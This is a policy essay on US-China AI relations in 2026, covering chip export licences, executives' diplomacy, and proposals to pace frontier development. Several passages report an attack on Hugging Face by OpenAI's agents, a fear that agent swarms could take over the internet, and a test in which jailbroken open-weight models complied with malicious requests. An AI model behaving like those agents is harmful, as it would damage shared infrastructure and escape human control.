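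The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the formal terms on 15 January. Until then, officials had worked from a presumption of denial, refusing a licence unless there was a strong reason to grant it. They now judge each application for chips of this class on its merits, provided the seller meets several conditions. Sales to China must not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for them. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States. The buyer must screen its customers to prevent barred organisations from using the chips remotely. Before each shipment is exported, an independent American laboratory must test samples from it in the United States.

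The licences control who may use the computing power, but none of the conditions concerns what the buyer's models can do or how the buyer tests them. Washington asked for money and customer checks in return for the chips, though it could have asked Chinese buyers for some safety practice. The government collects the money through a 25% tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way to China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

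The number of AI chips Washington had approved for sale to China became public only on 19 November 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced that Mast, a Republican, had used a power in the export-control statute to publish the data. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), companies sought permission between December and May to ship 3.4 million H200 and MI325X chips, and the Commerce Department approved about a quarter of them. Tencent's share was 150,000, Alibaba's 75,000, Baidu's 43,000 and the car maker BYD's 4,000. All four are on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies, and Chris McGuire, a former US official, questioned whether Commerce had done any serious security review. The department responded that its January rule had added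 significant security requirements.

### Huang's trip to Beijing

American licences were already in place, or close to it, when Trump went to Beijing in May. The White House's list of business guests, published on 11 May, did not include Huang. Semafor, citing Reuters, reported that officials wanted the visit to focus on agriculture and aviation. On 13 May, Huang boarded Air Force One at a stop in Alaska, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). It looked like a last-minute change, although Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites Nvidia sources who told Chinese media that the plan was two days old.

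Emirates 24/7's *Apple, Boeing, Citi, Tesla, Meta executives to join Trump's China trip* (2026) gives the final list of 18 executives. They appear to represent companies with something to sell, including banks, chip makers, Boeing and the grain trader Cargill. The leaders agreed during the visit to start an official AI dialogue, but nobody came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft, which build most of the leading American models. Elon Musk, who controls the developer xAI, was there for Tesla and SpaceX, and Meta sent an executive, Dina Powell McCormick. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) also puts Sam Altman of OpenAI on the trip, but he is not on the list.

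It is unclear how much the leaders discussed chips. According to Fudan's analysis, Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that export controls were "not a major topic". Trump first said that the H200 chip had not come up, then said that it had and that "something could happen on that". Reuters reported during the visit that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, but none had received any.

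### Why Beijing held back

Trump said China had chosen not to approve the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, had already taken a similar view of the H200 offer. In January, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted his remark that China was "rejecting" the chip.

The Fudan analysis objects that this mistakes effect for cause, and argues that the American terms themselves put Beijing off. In its account, chips that pass through the United States for testing might come back with a backdoor. The 25% charge looked like a levy on China's computing industry, and paying it would mean accepting Washington's authority over the supply chain. The analysis also concedes that Beijing had an industrial motive, since Chinese-made AI chips already had more than 41% of the domestic market in 2025.

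Beijing's next move fits the industrial motive better. In July, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities of Nvidia chips for training models, but should favour Chinese processors for inference (running the finished models), The Information reported, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. If Beijing mainly feared tampering, it would be unlikely to start by allowing the chips for training China's best models, although small numbers do limit the exposure. The rationing also gives Chinese chip makers a protected market where their products are good enough, while letting developers use Nvidia's where they aren't.

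### What arrived

Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips began in the summer. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received chips under Chinese import licences in August, but most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

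That left few places to send the chips. The January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites in most other countries, but American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. This probably explains why so many H200s ended up in Hong Kong.

| Stage | Number of chips | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to Washington, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million | Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X |
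| US approvals over the same months | 879,000 | Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X |
| Stockpile in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 | H200; two anonymous sources |
| Total that Beijing might approve, as of July 2026 | Possibly under 200,000 | H200; a press report |
| Deliveries to large internet companies by November 2026 | About 10,000 each for "several" of them | H200; one anonymous source |

Some sales went through. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. One of CNA's sources said an eight-chip H200 server cost about $900,000 on the unofficial mainland market, roughly three times the price a year earlier. At the earlier price, $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 chips. This crude estimate is much closer to the number Beijing seems to have let in than to the number that was waiting in Hong Kong.

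On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company was no longer shipping these products to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that Kress gave no reason. Possible reasons include the tighter rules on Chinese access to advanced chips that the Commerce Department had announced the previous day, and Huang's departure from the company shortly before.

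Huang had won over the American president, and the Chinese customers were eager. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that complies with the American rules, worth more than $35 billion at list prices. But Nvidia also needed the Chinese government's consent, which ten months after the rule changed still covered only a fraction of the licensed chips. In this case Beijing mostly settled the matter with the buyers, and Huang's standing with Chinese leaders seems to have counted for little.

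### The dinner for Xi

Trump gave a state dinner for Xi at the White House on 24 September. Xi sat with Trump at a table that included Huang, Tim Cook of Apple and Lisa Su of AMD, according to Lowenkron and Sullivan's *Tech titans, Trump fete China's Xi Jinping at lavish state dinner*. Musk, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were among the other invited guests. The Straits Times' *Tech titans mingle with Trump and Xi at state dinner* (2026) also names Sundar Pichai of Google. The frontier developers were much better represented than in May. Neither article mentions anyone from Anthropic, but neither gives the full guest list.

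Of the more than 130 people on that list, 19 belonged to the Chinese delegation, and none of them came from business. Several executives of Chinese companies had flown to Washington separately, but it is unclear whether anyone invited them. At the banquet in Beijing in May, Trump had sat only with relatives and officials from the two delegations. Seating plans are weak evidence of policy, but the two dinners are consistent with each other. Trump presented American executives as part of what his country brings to the relationship, while the Chinese leadership left the talking to officials at both dinners. Altman might have been able to speak with Xi, but the list included no Chinese developers for the American side to speak with.

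Bessent had proposed the AI incident channel days before the dinner, so the idea did not originate there. Sitting at Xi's table also did not secure the release of the chips in Hong Kong, and two months later Beijing was still withholding approval for large imports.

### Elon Musk's message in 2023

Musk is the only executive who has publicly described using a business trip to warn Chinese leaders about AI. He flew to China at the end of May 2023, when Tesla's Shanghai factory was making roughly half of the company's cars, and met the ministers for foreign affairs, commerce and industry. A few days later, in a live audio discussion on Twitter, he said that he had had productive talks with senior leaders about AI risk and the need for oversight, and that he understood China would regulate AI. In July he told two members of Congress that he had warned the Chinese that a digital superintelligence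 could end up running their country in place of the Communist Party, and that he thought they had taken the point seriously.

This framing was shrewd because it appealed to the party's interest in staying in power rather than to a foreign idea of safety. Musk also had access that scientists lack, and he was as well placed as any commercial visitor to deliver such a message.

China did issue rules on generative AI that July, so in a loose sense Musk was right. But the internet regulator had published a draft in April, seven weeks before he arrived, and the final version was less strict. The rules also deal with a different danger. They require AI services to respect "core socialist values", protect personal data and, in many cases, pass a security assessment before public release, but they contain nothing about systems that escape human control.

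The official talks in Geneva a year later are a better test of Musk's influence, since they were about the kind of risk he had described. The Chinese delegation reportedly showed little interest in that risk, so his message had not become a Chinese position. The diplomats may not have known what he had told their ministers, and one of his hosts, the foreign minister Qin Gang, had lost his post within two months of the visit.

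Musk's account is also the only one of what he said about AI. The Chinese summaries of his meetings dealt with electric cars and trade, and the foreign ministry emphasized his opposition to separating the US and Chinese economies, which was the part of the conversation Beijing could use. Musk had signed an open letter in March calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but in July he launched xAI to build such a model, which weakened what he had said about AI.

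Musk returned to China in April 2024 and met Premier Li Qiang. The same day, a Chinese industry association listed Tesla's Shanghai-built cars among those that met the country's data-security rules, which helped lift local bans on Teslas at sensitive sites. There is no sign that AI risk played any part in this.

### Apple, Microsoft and the trade fairs

Apple has more to lose in China than Tesla does. It assembles most iPhones and sells many of them there, and Cook has cultivated Chinese leaders for more than a decade. On AI, Apple has mostly dealt with the Chinese state by following its rules. Shortly before the generative AI rules took effect in August 2023, Apple removed more than 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese store because they lacked the necessary permits. In February 2025, Alibaba's chairman confirmed that Apple had turned to Alibaba for AI features on iPhones sold in China.

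Microsoft depends on China much less. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress in 2024 that the country supplied about 1.5% of revenue. Even so, the company has run a research laboratory in Beijing since 1998, and a Chinese partner operates its cloud service in China. It has also been talking to governments about rules for technology for longer than the others. But companies that are less vulnerable to pressure from Beijing also have less to offer it, which may be why Nvidia and Apple sat at Xi's table.

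American companies also appear at the two big technology conferences that Chinese authorities organise. Musk spoke by video at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2023, where he repeated his call for oversight of very advanced AI and promoted Tesla's robots and self-driving software. Tesla, Amazon and Alphabet took part in the 2025 conference, where Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization at the opening. The presence of foreign companies makes a Chinese initiative look more international, even though companies do not endorse the host's diplomacy by exhibiting.

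Intel, Qualcomm and Microsoft had stands at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2026. Global Times (2026), a party newspaper with an interest in the subject, reported that Microsoft's Chinese arm won an award for Copilot Cowork, an office assistant, and that AMD's Chinese arm won one for a processor. A few days earlier, the US government had ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, while Microsoft was still offering a DeepSeek model to its cloud customers. The American exhibits described in the report are commercial products, and none is about the safety of frontier models.

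### Useful contact or a compromised messenger

The argument for commercial ties rests mainly on continuity. Official AI talks stopped for two years after Geneva, but executives kept travelling to China. A company with factories there employs people who know which office decides what, and it has reason to argue against a complete break in both Washington and Beijing. Some business also creates a practical need for common safeguards. Global Times quotes Debora Comparin, who co-chairs an initiative on AI agents at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Comparin says that Chinese and American firms can work with Europeans on protocols that let agents from different developers interact securely. In October a foundation that develops open software for agents took on projects from both OpenAI and Alibaba. An agent that misbehaves across company boundaries costs everyone money, so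 companies have a commercial reason to want these safeguards.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to oppose an agreement to slow frontier AI development, because every large training run needs chips and a slowdown would cut demand for its main product. If Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told Chinese officials that restraint was unnecessary, they would learn nothing, since he would say so whether or not it was true. They would be surprised to hear him recommend restraint. Chinese officials would have reason to discount the same recommendation from Anthropic, because it supports the export controls that keep Nvidia's best chips out of China.

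Dependence on a market also gives its government influence over what a company says, even without threats. Nvidia could not tell from month to month why Beijing admitted some chips and kept others in Hong Kong, and a supplier in that position has good reason to avoid subjects that might annoy the officials who decide. That influence may be weakening in Nvidia's case, since China's share of its revenue has fallen from more than 20% to about 5%, according to figures cited in Fudan's analysis.

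A company also has to keep the trust of its own government, and Jensen Huang's recent troubles show how quickly it can lose that trust. He resigned in mid-November after reports of extramarital affairs, including one with Alice Huang, then an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia chips and is under investigation for smuggling them to China. The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* reports that US officials have accused Alice Huang of ties to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November after Trump called for his return. Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, quotes Trump as saying that the attorney general had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Jensen Huang. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate Banking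 Committee on 3 December, Huang (2026) said that he never gave Alice Huang confidential information and did not believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

The inquiry now covers Jensen Huang's trip to Beijing with Trump in May. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia's general counsel had told members that Alice Huang asked for a job handling the company's government relations in China while Jensen Huang was there. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Nvidia declined to comment. Jensen Huang told the senators that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics". Nobody has shown that Alice Huang influenced anything he said in Beijing. But if he now brought home a message from a Chinese minister, many in Congress would first ask who had given it to him.

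In The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, the Singapore economist Tan Kong Yam says China has learned that it cannot depend on the goodwill of individual American business leaders. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, expects Nvidia to concentrate on compliance so that nobody can again accuse it of being "too cosy with China". This probably rules Huang out for now as a go-between on issues other than chips, and perhaps on chips too.

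## What American AI companies ask governments to do about China

Nvidia needs permission from both the US and Chinese governments to sell its chips in China. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there, so they have little to ask of the Chinese government as sellers. Both companies have strong views on how governments should deal with China, which they usually present to the US government.

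Some American AI companies ask governments to agree with China on rules about AI risk, such as common tests, warnings about incidents or a slower pace of development. Some ask governments to keep Chinese developers behind by denying them advanced chips, chipmaking machines and access to American models. Anthropic asks for both, often in the same document. OpenAI's best-known proposals concern cooperation with China, although it has joined Anthropic and Google in condemning distillation. Nvidia opposes the chip controls and has spoken against slowing AI development.

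Most of the requests American AI companies make to governments about China are lobbying. They become private diplomacy when Chinese officials are in the audience, as they were at the UN Security Council in September 2026.

### Proposals for cooperation

On 13 May 2026, as Trump arrived in Beijing, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company would support a US-led global AI body that included China. Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S.* reports that he compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets safety standards for nuclear energy and includes China. He suggested that governments could build the new body by linking CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, with other countries' AI safety institutes.

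The comparison with the IAEA is loose. The IAEA sets standards, but it also inspects countries without nuclear weapons to check that they are not diverting material to bombs. The United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, accept inspections only at civilian sites that they volunteer. A close copy of the agency could therefore give the two leading AI powers common standards without letting either inspect the other's laboratories. Also, no single member leads the IAEA, and CAISI cannot stop the release of a model even in the United States. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, thought an agreement on cyber standards was possible but expected limited results, since the two countries still had to protect themselves from each other.

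In July, employees of the frontier companies made a more ambitious request. Their letter, which has more than 1,300 signatories by the count of IFP, an American think tank, called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. In automated AI research, AI systems design and train their successors. According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, Amodei and several chief scientists and company co-founders signed early, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Critics called the signatories naive about China and asked why companies needed Washington to stop work they could stop themselves.

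The employees had a partial answer, since a government can build the capacity to slow development without using it yet. IFP recommends that American officials use their dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability gains and prepare verification measures. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) made a similar case for the September talks. That month, the governments announced an incident channel and further talks.

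Amodei (2026) set out the most detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build the next generation (recursive self-improvement). The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the internet.

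His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company admits outside evaluators with nearly the same access as its employees. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They would need government support, partly because competition law may stand in the way.
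3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators immediately and called on governments to make its competitors do the same. Coordination with China is the least developed step, but The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports some specific ideas. Governments would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. They might then agree on a "speed limit" for recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks a complete global pause is unlikely because it would be extremely hard to verify.

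By that night, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Trump rejected the idea the next day, saying "whoever wins AI, wins".

### The speeches to the Security Council

On 23 September Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council. China has a permanent seat there, so both men were speaking directly and publicly to the Chinese government, which they rarely do. Altman said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions about AI and that governments accountable to their people should shape them. The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) also quotes him as saying that rival countries had sometimes come together in the past "in the face of a powerful new technology".

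Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) lists Amodei's more specific requests: agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better evaluation and verification, and international mechanisms for reporting serious incidents. None of them was about chips. Eleven days earlier, he had called for tighter controls on China in an essay, but with a Chinese ambassador in the room he presented only the cooperative parts of his programme.

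He also promised that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe, according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with his argument in the essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. The two statements are compatible if the New York promise was about Anthropic's own releases and the essay was about the whole industry's progress. They conflict if making AI safe takes longer than the lead allows.

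China's public reply was closer to what the companies were asking for than the US government's was, although Washington is usually seen as the more willing of the two. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, opposed a global regulatory body and wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing best practice. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. But Fu's wording was general, and supporting emergency mechanisms at the UN commits China to much less than opening DeepSeek's laboratory to foreign evaluators would.

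Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, spoke at the same meeting and objected to the companies treating competition as something outside their control. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes him as saying that the race is "not a law of nature" but the result of choices, including the companies' own. He still wanted binding international rules.

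### OpenAI's limits on capability and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November both companies returned to the subject. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for American legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei welcomed the planned incident channel with China and said again that he wanted to coordinate with Beijing "while also holding the line on export controls". A domestic speed limit would at least give American negotiators a working rule to offer China, and they currently have none.

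On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, discussed the proposal alongside Amodei's and took it as a sign that OpenAI also wants to pace AI development.

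The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the unit for such limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance on average (a geometric average) has a perplexity of ten, and a lower number means better prediction.

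Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that using it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is scored on its success. This training can make a model much better at its work without making it better at predicting text.

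Choosing a measure is even harder when China is involved. Perplexity depends on the test text, so Chinese and American laboratories would first have to agree on a text and its language. Each side would then have to trust the other's figures for unreleased models or let outsiders run the test. A limit that only American laboratories accept would not slow DeepSeek or Alibaba.

### Keeping China behind

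Anthropic already barred access from inside China and other restricted regions. In September 2025 it also stopped selling to companies anywhere that have a majority owner headquartered in one of those regions. The rule covers a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore, but not a firm in which Chinese investors hold 49%. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said that no other frontier company had gone this far, and presented the ban as part of a duty to put American national security first. Anthropic's refusal in Singapore to give Beijing access to Mythos was consistent with this policy.

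Anthropic can choose its customers but cannot control the chip trade, so it asks the government to do that. Chhabra called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the most significant factor under American control that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) makes the case most fully. It was published on 14 May, the day after Lehane proposed a global body that would include China.

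The paper compares two futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. In the other, Chinese laboratories are level with American ones or a few months behind, and Chinese companies win much of the world market with cheaper systems. Anthropic expects the outcome to depend mainly on the supply of computing power for training and running models. It cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

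Anthropic calls the existing controls incredibly successful, but in May it estimated the American lead at "at least several months". It says the gap is small because China gets around the controls. Prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, which was possible because American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. Another explanation is that Chinese engineers need less computing power than Anthropic assumes. Chinese executives have complained about a shortage of computing power, which is evidence against this explanation, but executives whose companies are behind also have reason to blame a shortage.

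The paper recommends that Washington close these routes, tighten controls on chip-making equipment and promote American AI abroad. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei went further and proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chip-making tools with each other and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. China could therefore join eventually, but only if the Communist Party first changed how it governs.

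Washington has responded inconsistently. It approved large chip sales to China while Anthropic was arguing for fewer, then tightened restrictions in November.

### The dispute over distillation

Anthropic says the other way Chinese laboratories keep up is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This saves them much of the research that went into the stronger model. Anthropic says the laboratories use thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around its access rules, and it calls the practice industrial espionage. It also links distillation to chip controls, because a laboratory still needs considerable computing power to train on the answers it collects.

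Three US agencies, including the FBI, took up the complaint in September 2026. China's commerce ministry replied that many AI companies use distillation and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

The American companies object to competitors using false accounts to distill their models, not to distillation itself, which is common and harms nobody when a company trains a small model on the outputs of its own large one. The ministry's defence of the technique therefore does not address their charge, which is a factual claim about particular accounts and companies. But Anthropic has asked Congress to state clearly that such distillation is illegal, which suggests that current law is not entirely clear.

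China now argues, according to Trivium China, that a ban on distillation would be an unfair trading practice and evidence of American technological hegemony. The commerce ministry, which runs China's export controls, could use that argument to justify countermeasures. Companies and security agencies raised distillation as theft, but it may end up being negotiated in the trade talks alongside tariffs and rare earths.

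### Beijing's replies on pacing and Mythos

Two days after Amodei's September essay, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. He did not say that the risks were imaginary or comment on a speed limit.

State media were blunter. Global Times dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook", and its editorial, as reported in The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), said that the essay's real purpose was to curb China's AI development. The essay gives this hostile reading some support. It calls for continued restrictions on chips and chip-making equipment, and Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world. A Chinese official could conclude from these stated positions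 alone that Amodei wanted China to stay behind.

Anthropic's power also worries people in China. Its 2028 paper quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who reacted to Mythos by saying that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Anthropic uses the remark to show the value of the American lead, but it is equally good evidence of why China would want to end that lead. Chinese officials had already argued that they needed similar models to defend their infrastructure. The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a national system to prevent and manage AI security risks. That would be a defensive response, though he was speaking about AI risks in general.

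In an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation would look like if the United States wants China's help with frontier safety while limiting its access to frontier computing power.

### Why a lead might make an agreement possible

Anthropic does have an answer, which is that restriction prepares the way for cooperation. Its argument, assembled from the 2028 paper and Amodei's essays and interviews, runs as follows:

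1. If American and Chinese laboratories are level, neither side can afford to hold back.
2. Computing power largely determines which side leads, and the United States can limit China's supply.
3. Tighter controls, together with action against distillation, could therefore secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.
4. American companies could spend part of that lead on safety without falling behind.
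5. The lead would also give Washington better terms in negotiations with Beijing.

It follows that a government that wants a safety agreement should tighten controls now.

The claim about evenly matched competitors is the easiest to accept. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that it would be rational for both sides to keep pushing if they were neck and neck at every stage. Governments would be reluctant to regulate, and companies would cut their tests short. Bengio's objection applies here too, because a company that says it has no choice is also responding to its American competitors. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still race one another even if they had a large lead over China.

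The claim about computing power can be tested, at least in principle. If Washington closes the routes that Anthropic describes and the gap still does not grow, the claim is probably wrong. The forecast of 12 to 24 months depends on simultaneous success against smuggling, offshore data centres and distillation.

TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes Amodei as wanting to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible" to give them breathing room. The size of the lead limits how much extra time they can gain for safety work. If the lead is 12 months and American laboratories halve their speed while Chinese ones keep theirs, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after two years. By then, American laboratories have gained one extra year for safety work, and they cannot gain more without falling behind unless China slows down too.

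Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, about what the hoped-for lead would provide, could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He therefore considers an agreement with China necessary and thinks it cannot wait for a comfortable lead. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China. The two men disagree largely about how hard the technical problem is, which nobody knows yet.

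The Indian Express reports that Amodei argued there could be more room for negotiation if the United States widens its lead over the next three to five years. But he also fears that a swarm of agents could take over the internet in 6 to 12 months. If both are right, the worst danger could arrive well before the better bargaining position. He can reply that the narrow agreements need not wait and that his three steps can overlap. That is reasonable, but it means the most urgent agreements have to succeed without the wider lead.

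The weakest part of the argument is the claim about Beijing's response. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He thinks Washington should be ready to threaten throttling, that is, holding China back, and to give it up in exchange for a deal in which both countries pace. This pressure works only if China can end it by agreeing, and Anthropic has not said which chip controls, if any, it would want lifted in return for Chinese restraint.

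The record of official talks partly supports both sides. When officials met in Geneva in 2024, American controls on advanced chips had been in force for about a year and a half, and the Chinese delegation reportedly turned from runaway AI to export controls as soon as it could, as Anthropic's critics would predict. In 2026, though, alarm over Mythos, where an American company was clearly ahead, helped revive the dialogue. A demonstrated lead may bring Beijing into talks, even if the measures that protect the lead then dominate them.

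### The security dilemma

Political scientists call it a security dilemma when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, the other responds in kind, and both end up worse off. Chip controls fit this pattern well. Washington describes them as protection against a dangerous rival, while Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold China back and spends more on its own chips and models.

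Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, applies this to the lead that Amodei wants. An overwhelming American advantage may look like a safety margin from San Francisco, but China could conclude that it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine Foreign Policy, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or try to disrupt American AI development before an American advantage became permanent. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei never explains what the lead is in, how large it must be, or how better models turn into military dominance when a country also needs factories, energy and engineers.

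The objection is strongest if people on both sides believe that the first country to reach very advanced AI wins everything. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* finds that this zero-sum belief is common among American policymakers and think tanks. Amodei has encouraged it in his writing by comparing a country three years behind in powerful AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. A Chinese general who accepted this comparison would not wait calmly for a safety agreement.

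Anthropic could fairly answer that an even race is dangerous too and that, as its 2028 paper points out, China launched major chip programmes before the United States imposed the controls. The security dilemma therefore means that a lead has a drawback which Anthropic's argument leaves out, though it does not show that China would stop if the controls were dropped. The drawback grows as the lead approaches the size that Anthropic wants.

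So far the charge of containment has not stopped official talks. Twelve days after Amodei's essay, Trump and Xi agreed to hold an AI dialogue and set up an incident channel. Both governments had already rejected pacing, so the talks could proceed on a subject that required neither to slow down. Suspicion of containment probably does the most damage to proposals to limit capability, because a limit would take away the trailing country's chance to catch up.

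### Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face

Two days before Amodei's essay appeared, Jensen Huang of Nvidia spoke against slowing down, according to Parekh, who agrees with Huang. Huang has long argued that chip controls help Chinese competitors by giving them a market without Nvidia. Anthropic replies that China's own chips remain far behind, and cites a Chinese cloud executive who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow the country's progress towards self-sufficiency.

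Beijing's conduct in 2026 is awkward for both companies. Beijing held back most of the H200s that Washington had licensed, so selling to China did not keep it dependent on Nvidia in the way Huang had hoped. Beijing also does not seem desperate enough for computing power to accept limits on AI in exchange for more, since it turned away hundreds of thousands of American chips.

Meta's disagreement is older and concerns openness. In his 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg argued that American companies should not close their models to keep them from China, because China would probably steal them anyway and closing them would mainly hurt American allies, universities and small firms. A year later he said that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Parekh does not list him among the executives who endorsed pacing in September, but that does not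 mean he opposes it.

Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, spoke at the same Security Council session as Altman and Amodei and said that "the world needs open-source AI more than ever to defend itself." He said Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to respond to the July attack by OpenAI's agents because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools.

Delangue has a business interest in this because Hugging Face distributes open models. According to Trivium China, about 70% of the adapted models on the platform now derive from Chinese ones. Anthropic's worry about such models is also well founded. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and in tests by CAISI, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for evading safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Hugging Face's defenders found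 a Chinese model useful because its safeguards were looser, and attackers would find it useful for the same reason.

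## How far Chinese AI companies can speak for themselves

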